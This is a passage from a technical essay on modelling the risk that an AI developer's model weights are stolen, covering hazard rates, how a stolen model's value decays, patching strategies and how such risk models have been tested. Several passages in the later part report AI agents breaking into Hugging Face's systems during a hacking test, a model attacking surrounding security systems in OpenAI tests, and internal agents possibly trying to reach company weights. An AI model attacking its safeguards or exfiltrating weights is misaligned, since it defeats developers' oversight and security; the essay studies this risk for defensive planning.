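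Suppose the limit makes copying the weights take 60 days. An outside intruder who has already reached them has a 0.05 probability of finishing before eviction if the median dwell time is 14 days, and a 0.71 probability if it is 122 days. The limit would stop most intruders whom defenders find quickly but fewer than a third of the patient ones. A DBN should represent the copying time as a timer.

### Forecasts and Bayesian models

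In December 2024, *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, on the prediction-pooling website Metaculus, gave a median of 65% that someone would steal or leak the weights of a frontier developer's AI system before 2030, based on only six people's predictions. At a constant rate, 65% over five years is about 1.7% a month for all frontier developers together. The chance of no theft or leak during 2025 would then be 81%, so the lack of a confirmed case that year is only weak evidence against the forecast.

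Searches of the research literature found no published DBN of an AI developer's network, but several works are close in method or subject. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk from AI, and calls them underexplored in AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds such networks. They use an AI's scores on hacking benchmarks as evidence to estimate how much more damage attackers could do with its help, for example a ransomware gang at the third of RAND's attacker capability levels. If an attack needs several techniques, the model multiplies their probabilities, as an attack graph does.

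These networks don't model the AI developer as the victim. They also can't estimate the chance of success in one stage of an attack given success in another, a limit that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges. A weight-theft model needs such estimates, for example when a monitoring alert shows that an intruder already has a foothold.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) is the closest match in how it treats time. It defines the risk of an AI system as expected harm over a stated period and updates the estimate throughout the system's life. It uses one fast-changing hidden state to track what the AI system is doing, and three slow-changing ones to represent risk from the system's data, hardware and model. When the system behaves unexpectedly, CENTRY revises the slow states to account for it. But it learns only from the system's interactions with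 its surroundings, and copying the weights doesn't change how the original model behaves. CENTRY would therefore miss a quiet theft of the weights unless someone added evidence from the computer network.

For now, anyone who wants the probability for a particular developer has to build the model and choose the hazards. The calculations below use illustrative hazards.

### What a theft costs on a given date

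The cumulative probability from the previous section counts a theft in the first week of training the same as one on release day. To distinguish them we need the remaining value, which is what the stolen copy is worth to the thief from that day on, or equivalently the loss it causes. The expected loss is then

expected loss = sum over all slices of (chance that the weights are still safe) × (hazard in this slice) × (remaining value)

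One way to value a stolen model is by the computing power someone else would need to build an equally good one. A checkpoint from halfway through training saves the thief half the work, so the value of the latest checkpoint rises linearly during the run. After training ends, the model's value falls as other developers find methods that need less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. We can therefore score the finished model at 100 points on the day training ends and halve the score every eight months.

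Suppose the training run lasts four months, internal use two months, public serving 22 months, and storage five years. The hazard of compromise is a constant 0.5% a month during training and internal use, 1% during public serving, when more machines hold the weights, and 0.1% in storage.

| Phase | Hazard per month | Chance that the first theft falls in this phase | Average value when stolen | Expected loss in points |
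|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (checkpoints) | 0.5% | 2.0% | 50 | 1.0 |
| Internal use | 0.5% | 1.0% | 92 | 0.9 |
| Public serving | 1% | 19.6% | 39 | 7.6 |
| Storage, five years | 0.1% | 4.6% | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The last three rows cover the finished model, which counts as safe when training ends even if someone has stolen a checkpoint. In the first month of serving, for example, the chance that it is still safe is 0.99, the hazard is 0.01 and the average value is about 80 points, so that month contributes 0.8 points.

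Storage accounts for 18% of the chance that someone steals the finished model but only about 1% of the expected loss. If the developer kept the weights for twenty years instead of five, the chance of a theft from storage would rise to 17%, almost as high as during service, but the expected loss would hardly change. The hazard during the internal phase is only half as high as during service, yet the internal phase contributes the most loss per month because nobody outside the company has the model yet, so a thief gets the longest lead.

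These results depend heavily on how fast the value falls:

| Time for the value to halve | Expected loss, finished model | Share of it from storage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.6 | 0.2% |
| 8 months | 8.6 | 1.3% |
| 16 months | 13.3 | 4.4% |
| Never | 25.2 | 18% |

For a commercial rival, the value may fall faster than the eight-month rate, because it has other ways to catch up. Chinese developers publish strong open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the Chinese company Moonshot as saying that its open model Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them on certain tasks. Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*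 (2026) reports that US agencies say six Chinese AI firms have done this on a large scale with American models. Distillation becomes much easier once the public can use a model, so the value may drop more sharply after release than the smooth curve implies.

For misuse, the value of stolen weights may hardly fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stolen weights carry risks like those of open weights, possibly without any of the safeguards. A model that can help design a weapon is as capable five years after release as on the first day, and the thief's gain shrinks only as other models with the same ability spread. Until such models exist, the bottom row of the table applies to this kind of harm, and in that row storage matters a great deal. A developer that plans to keep a dangerous model indefinitely should therefore work out both versions.

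A thief who copies a checkpoint may later steal the finished model too. If someone copies a checkpoint worth 50 points at the halfway mark, the one-way "ever stolen" node becomes true and can't register any later theft. A patient intruder with a median stay of 122 days has a 71% chance of still being inside when the run ends two months later. If an intruder who is still inside always copies the finished model, the expected loss is 50 + 0.71 × 50, or about 85 points. The node should instead record the most valuable version stolen so far.

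The assumption that a checkpoint's value rises linearly with training progress is only a rough guess. If most of a model's usefulness comes from post-training, early checkpoints are worth less than this assumes. If value rises with the square of progress instead, the expected loss during training falls from 1.0 to about 0.7.

### When conditions change

Several of these inputs can change partway through the calendar. When one does, the modeller should replace it from that date onwards and keep the current probabilities for where the attacker is and what has been stolen.

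In the simplest case, a paused run, the checkpoint stops gaining value but remains exposed. A model that ties value to the calendar would wrongly let it keep rising. In the example, a one-month pause halfway through training adds 0.5% × 50, or 0.25 points of expected loss. If the developer uses the month to halve the hazard for the rest of training and the internal phase, it saves about 0.8 points, roughly three times the loss the pause adds. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened network isolation and monitoring, and held back some larger runs until the end of August. It wanted to contain its own models, but better isolation also hinders intruders.

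Adding a serving region puts the weights on more machines. If attackers have to break into each region separately, a second region of the same size doubles the serving hazard, and the chance of theft over 22 months rises from 20% to 36%. If both regions run the same software and attackers hit both at once, the hazard barely changes. The modeller also has to decide whether the new region starts uncompromised or with an intruder already inside.

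Stronger attackers change several inputs at once, because they are more likely to hold a private exploit, move faster inside the network and are harder to evict. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI agents at many stages of their attacks, from reconnaissance to copying data out. Attackers also choose when to attack. If the serving hazard is proportional to the remaining value but still averages 1% a month, compromise is most likely when the most value remains, and the expected loss from serving rises from 7.6 to 9.7 points, an increase that a table with one average hazard per phase does not capture.

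Finally, AI agents may be working inside the network. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Each agent needs accounts and permissions, so the risk model needs a row for an agent that starts with a foothold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. A Metaculus question with 14 forecasters, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, showed a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had also copied OpenAI's weights. That forecast doesn't cover copying that goes unconfirmed.

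The rate for this row will change with every new model. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Neither figure is a hazard rate, because OpenAI designed the tests to provoke such attacks and did not measure how often similar situations arise in a normal month.

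Agents may also fail together because they run on the same weights. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance a month of trying to get at the company's weights. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attempt in a month is about 63%. If they all react identically to the same situation, that chance is 0.1%, but all 1,000 would try at once. A DBN can represent the range between these cases with a shared node for how the current model behaves. The modeller should revise that node's probability table whenever the developer deploys a new version.

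## How far the models have been tested

Every hazard in the previous section was assumed, so the results would be easier to trust if similar models had predicted real compromises. No published study appears to have checked a DBN's estimate of compromise risk against what later happened to a real organisation. Most existing tests compare a model with another version of itself, though a few compare simpler related models with expert judgement or with what attackers did.

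### Simulations with no outcome to check

Frigault tested his models by simulation because there was no public collection of real attack graphs. One program generated random attack graphs of up to about 160 nodes, and another turned each graph into a static Bayesian network. In one set of graphs, about 70% of the nodes had four incoming and four outgoing arrows and the rest had fewer. In another, the arrows were spread uniformly. In a third, he fixed the size at 60 nodes and varied the share of starting conditions, which are conditions that exist before the attack begins, such as an open network port.

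For each graph he counted the non-zero entries in the probability tables and measured the size of the stored file. The file grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, and the share of starting conditions had little effect on its size. These results show that the tables fit on an ordinary computer, but they don't test whether the probabilities are right. They are also weak evidence of how much computation a DBN needs, because its exact forward calculation may need a joint table over every attack step.

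The thesis tests the DBN itself only on small examples with hand-picked scores. It adds to the 2008 model a coefficient for how likely an attacker is to keep a step already completed. At the highest setting, attackers never lose a step, and in the two-flaw example the probability of reaching the goal passes 0.99 in all three runs. At a lower setting, one run levels off at about 0.69. Only data on real intrusions could show which setting is better.

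*Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System*, a 2025 study of train control, also uses probabilities set by hand, including a 0.9 chance that risk in a component carries over to the next iteration. It compares a version of the model that includes the protective design of the computers controlling track switches and signals with one that leaves it out. After 120 iterations, the whole system is at risk without the protection, while the risk stays below 0.6 with it.

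The paper finds that risk spreads faster among the control centre's computers than among the trackside equipment, and treats this as proof that the method is correct because engineers would expect it. But the author had set the chance of spread inside the control centre at 0.5 and the chance over the protected signalling links at 0.001, so the result largely follows from the inputs. The outputs also can't be read as probabilities of compromise, because the author enters a "risk level" of 2 where the formula needs a probability, and the iterations don't correspond to any number of days.

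### Attackers and patches in one simulation

*VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the processes described in earlier sections. It simulates a company network of 100 machines for a year. Flaws from 2020 become active on their real disclosure dates, a defender with limited time works through a queue of patches, and an attacker moves from machine to machine towards the databases. The attacker is a program trained by reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

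The simulation has two attackers, based on the hacking groups APT41 and APT28. The APT41 attacker tries to steal or destroy data on at least three database machines, and the APT28 attacker tries to knock at least three of them offline. The defender follows one of three rules, patching first the flaws with the highest CVSS scores, those on the best-connected machines, or those on the machines that matter most. Della Penna and colleagues ran each combination 100 times, on two network layouts and at three levels of defender effort. The table shows the share of runs in which APT41 reached its goal on a layered network.

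| Patching rule | Low effort | Regular effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest CVSS score first | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Best-connected machines first | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Most important machines first | 56% | 30% | 3% |

With no defender, both attackers always succeeded. APT28 was harder to stop, and it still succeeded in 81% of runs on the layered network against the best rule at high effort.

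The third rule's advantage comes partly from the test's design. The attacker's reward for each action is multiplied by the importance of the machine, and the defender's rule ranks flaws by the same quantity, so the defender protects the machines the attacker was trained to target. Della Penna and colleagues acknowledge that they reward the attacker for going after critical assets, and defend this as realistic for goal-oriented groups. The assumption is reasonable for theft of model weights, where the target is obvious, but less so for a company that has misjudged which of its machines matter.

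Other assumptions raise or lower the success rates. The defender only patches and never looks for intruders, which favours the attacker. Two other assumptions favour the defender. Patching a compromised machine removes the attacker unless the attacker has taken a separate step to keep access, and the average flaw is patched 3 to 13 days after the defender learns of it, compared with measured medians of 9 to 107 days for real organisations.

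The paper reports that APT41 never reached its goal in 100 runs on the second layout, at high effort and with the third rule, yet it also gives a mean time of 270 days to reach that goal. Such a mean can include only the runs that succeeded within the year, so it measures delay poorly when most attackers fail.

### Comparisons with experts, attackers and real intrusions

*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) presents an early model that derives the expected time to compromise from the visible flaws and the attacker's skill. Its case study compares this time for an industrial control system before and after a set of security improvements, but both times are estimates from the model.

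Some tests use expert opinion instead. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes a Turing test of P2CySeMoL, a tool that estimates a system's security from a model of its design. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's work from a person's. A tool that passes gives answers like an expert's, but experts can be wrong about attack probabilities, especially for attacks that few of them have seen.

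*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) is the most direct test of an attack graph. Sommestad and Sandström used MulVAL, the software that Singhal and Ou relied on, to predict which machines attackers could take over, then compared the predictions with the machines attackers did take over in two days. The predictions were poor. The attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL classed as impossible to compromise. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame errors by the vulnerability scanner that supplied the list of flaws and the way MulVAL interpreted that list.

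A DBN built on such a graph gives any missing route a probability of zero in every time slice, however carefully the modeller has estimated exploit and patch times. The graph failed a test against people trying to break in, but the exercise doesn't show how large the error would be for a network whose owner keeps a better inventory. It also tested only which machines would be compromised, not when.

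The best evidence on timing comes from *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014). It uses intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years to test the common assumption that intrusions follow a Poisson process, with exponentially distributed gaps between them. Log-normal distributions, which have longer tails, fitted the number of intrusions and the gaps between them better. A Pareto distribution, also long-tailed, fitted the time to the first intrusion better. The time to compromise also tended to shorten with each successive intrusion on the same computer.

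These findings are evidence against the simplest version of the running example, in which footholds arrive independently at a steady rate. They fit the refinements better, because a mixture of well and badly protected machines produces a long tail, and an attacker who keeps a stolen password comes back sooner. The data cover only detected intrusions, so they can't show how long attackers who avoid detection take.

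| Work | What it tests | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Frigault | Size of the probability tables | Other random graphs |
| *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System* | Effect of a protective design | Another version of the model |
| Della Penna and colleagues | Three patching rules | Each other, in simulation |
| McQueen and colleagues | Effect of security improvements | Another run of the model |
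| *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* | Assessments by software | Expert judgement |
| Sommestad and Sandström | Which machines attackers can take over | Attackers in a two-day exercise |
| *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* | Timing of intrusions | Intrusions detected on real computers |

Abraham and Nair's 2,000 simulated attacks belong with the first four.

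### When attackers respond to the patching rule

Even real attack data can mislead if the attackers would have behaved differently under another defence. Della Penna and colleagues trained their attacker on a network with no defender, so the attacker reacts when an attack fails but has not learned to plan around a patching rule. If they had trained it against the third rule, the 3% might be higher.

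Replay, a common way to evaluate patching rules on historical data, has a similar flaw. The analyst works out which recorded attacks each rule would have blocked and picks the rule that blocks the most. This assumes that an attacker who found one vulnerability patched would have given up instead of trying another.

Suppose a company suffered 100 successful attacks last year. Sixty used a flaw in its VPN software, 50 used a flaw in its storage server, and some used both. The company can quickly patch only one of the two. In a replay of last year's attacks, patching the VPN leaves 40 successful attacks and patching the storage server leaves 50, so the VPN should come first. But blocked attackers may try another route, which works 60% of the time if the VPN was patched and 10% of the time if the storage server was patched. If they all try again, patching the VPN leaves 40 + 36 = 76 successful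 attacks and patching the storage server leaves 50 + 5 = 55. Patching the storage server becomes the better choice once about a third of blocked attackers try again.

A fairer comparison treats patching as a leader-follower game, in which the defender commits to a rule and attackers then choose their best response. The analyst compares rules by the loss that remains after attackers respond. Refitting the rule to new attack data may not solve the problem. If attackers move to the storage server once the company has patched the VPN, the new data will favour patching the storage server first, and the attackers can then move back.

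*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker and a defender who each have incomplete information. The attacker estimates whether each flaw has been patched and attacks only those that probably haven't been. The defender estimates how far the attacker has got and patches accordingly. A Bayesian network describes how the system changes. The defender's action changes the patches, the patches and the attacker's action determine what is compromised, and the chance of detection depends on the attacker's action and the defender's detection tools. In effect, this is a DBN with the two players' choices as extra inputs. The paper reports better protection than patching by CVSS score alone, but this result also comes from a simulation.

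A DBN can partly account for attackers who switch routes when blocked. If records show that attackers blocked at the VPN usually turn to phishing within a month, a modeller can add an arrow from the VPN's patch node to the attacker's choice of route in the next slice. In the running example with a 14-day dwell time, halving the median patching time lowers the yearly risk from 22% to 15%, or only to about 19% if attackers replace half of the prevented footholds by other means.

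A DBN can't predict how attackers would respond to an untried rule, because its tables describe behaviour under past defences. The modeller has to get that response from a game model or from assumptions, put it into the tables, and check whether the preferred rule still performs best. Opportunistic criminals who scan the whole internet may barely react to what one company does, so replay may be good enough for them. A state that wants one developer's model weights has a strong reason to adapt to that developer's defences.

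### Why theft forecasts are hard to check

Suppose five AI developers go five years without a known theft of weights, or 25 developer-years. If each developer independently had a 5% risk of theft per year, there would still be a 28% chance of no thefts, so the record couldn't rule out that rate.

If the running example's theft rate of 22% a year were correct and victims noticed every theft, the chance of 25 developer-years without a known theft would be only 0.2%, so that record would make the rate easy to reject. If victims noticed only one theft in five, the chance would be 32%. The record depends on the theft rate multiplied by the chance of discovery, so no number of years without a known theft can separate the two without outside evidence on how often victims notice.

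Forecasts also change what people do. A developer that sees an estimated 50% risk of theft will probably tighten its security. If no theft follows, the estimate may have been wrong or the response may have worked. Scoring the forecast fairly would require recording the patching and detection rates it assumed and checking whether the developer kept to them.

### Testing the parts on cases that happen often

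The parts of a DBN are easier to test than its final output because there is more data on them. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its list in six months, but there is no publicly confirmed theft of model weights.

To test the exploit-timing part, a modeller can fit π and G to flaws published before a cut-off date, then forecast which later flaws attackers will exploit within 30 days. The split should be by date because a random split would put flaws from the same months in both the training and test sets, and the test would no longer show whether the model still forecasts well when attackers' speed changes. The modeller should also use only what was known on the day of each forecast, and wait several months before scoring, since evidence of exploitation often surfaces late.

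The main test is calibration, which means checking whether attackers exploited about 10% of the flaws that received a 10% forecast. Simple accuracy is uninformative because only about 1.4% of flaws are ever exploited, so a model that always predicts "no" would be right more than 98% of the time. EPSS is a better baseline because it already publishes 30-day exploitation probabilities.

Patch timing can be tested in the same way, and the Qualys figures allow a rough check. Using each year's share of cases still open 28 days after KEV listing to forecast the next year's share would have given errors of 10, 8 and 8 percentage points. A company with its own records could test whether separate rates for laptops and servers give better forecasts.

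A developer can estimate the time from foothold to theft by hiring a red team, which attacks the company with its permission. The estimate must include unfinished attempts, because averaging only the successes makes theft look faster than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs ten exercises of up to 20 days each. Six teams reach the target, after 4, 6, 9, 11, 14 and 16 days, and four run out of time. The successes average 10 days. If teams succeed at a constant rate, the right estimate is the total time spent by all ten teams, 140 days, divided by the six successes, or about 23 days. With the 14-day median dwell time, the probability that theft comes before eviction is then 0.46, instead of 0.25 under the assumed 60 days. Red teams have legal limits and may not need to copy terabytes of data unnoticed, so their times are only a rough guide to a real thief's.

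### Scoring forecasts for many organisations

A model can also be tested on break-ins at ordinary companies, where compromises are more common and victims discover more of them. An insurer or a security company with many similar clients could forecast each client's probability of compromise and, a year later, compare the forecasts with claims or incidents.

The Brier score grades such forecasts by averaging, over all companies, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the company was compromised and 0 if not. Lower is better. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies are compromised during the year, and the model identifies 200 companies as high-risk, including 28 of those 50.

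| Forecast | High-risk group (200) | Other companies (800) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure for everyone | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Model, well calibrated | 15% | 2.5% | 0.0455 |
| Model, same ranking but too high | 60% | 10% | 0.0920 |
| Running example's figure for everyone | 22% | 22% | 0.0764 |

The second and third rows rank the companies identically, so they are equally useful for deciding whom to help first. But the overestimates in the third row score almost twice as badly as the 5% figure, which uses no information about individual companies. Dividing a severity score by ten could easily produce such overestimates. The improvement in the second row looks small because most of the Brier score for rare events comes from the few compromises that occur. A test would need many companies to show that the gain isn't luck.

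The score also penalises false certainty. Forecasting zero probability for the machines that MulVAL rated impossible to compromise would have scored 0.29, worse than the 0.21 for a forecast of 29%. The logarithmic score, a common alternative that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would have given the zero forecast an infinite penalty.

A model whose parts all pass these tests can still give the wrong risk for the network as a whole. In the earlier example of ten machines with the same flaw, each machine had the same chance of compromise in all three cases, but the chance that at least one was compromised ranged from 0.24 to 0.93 depending on what the machines shared. Checking machines one at a time would not reveal this difference. Modellers also need to test the dependencies between machines, for example by forecasting how many will be compromised in the same week and comparing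 the forecast with incident records from a large group of companies.
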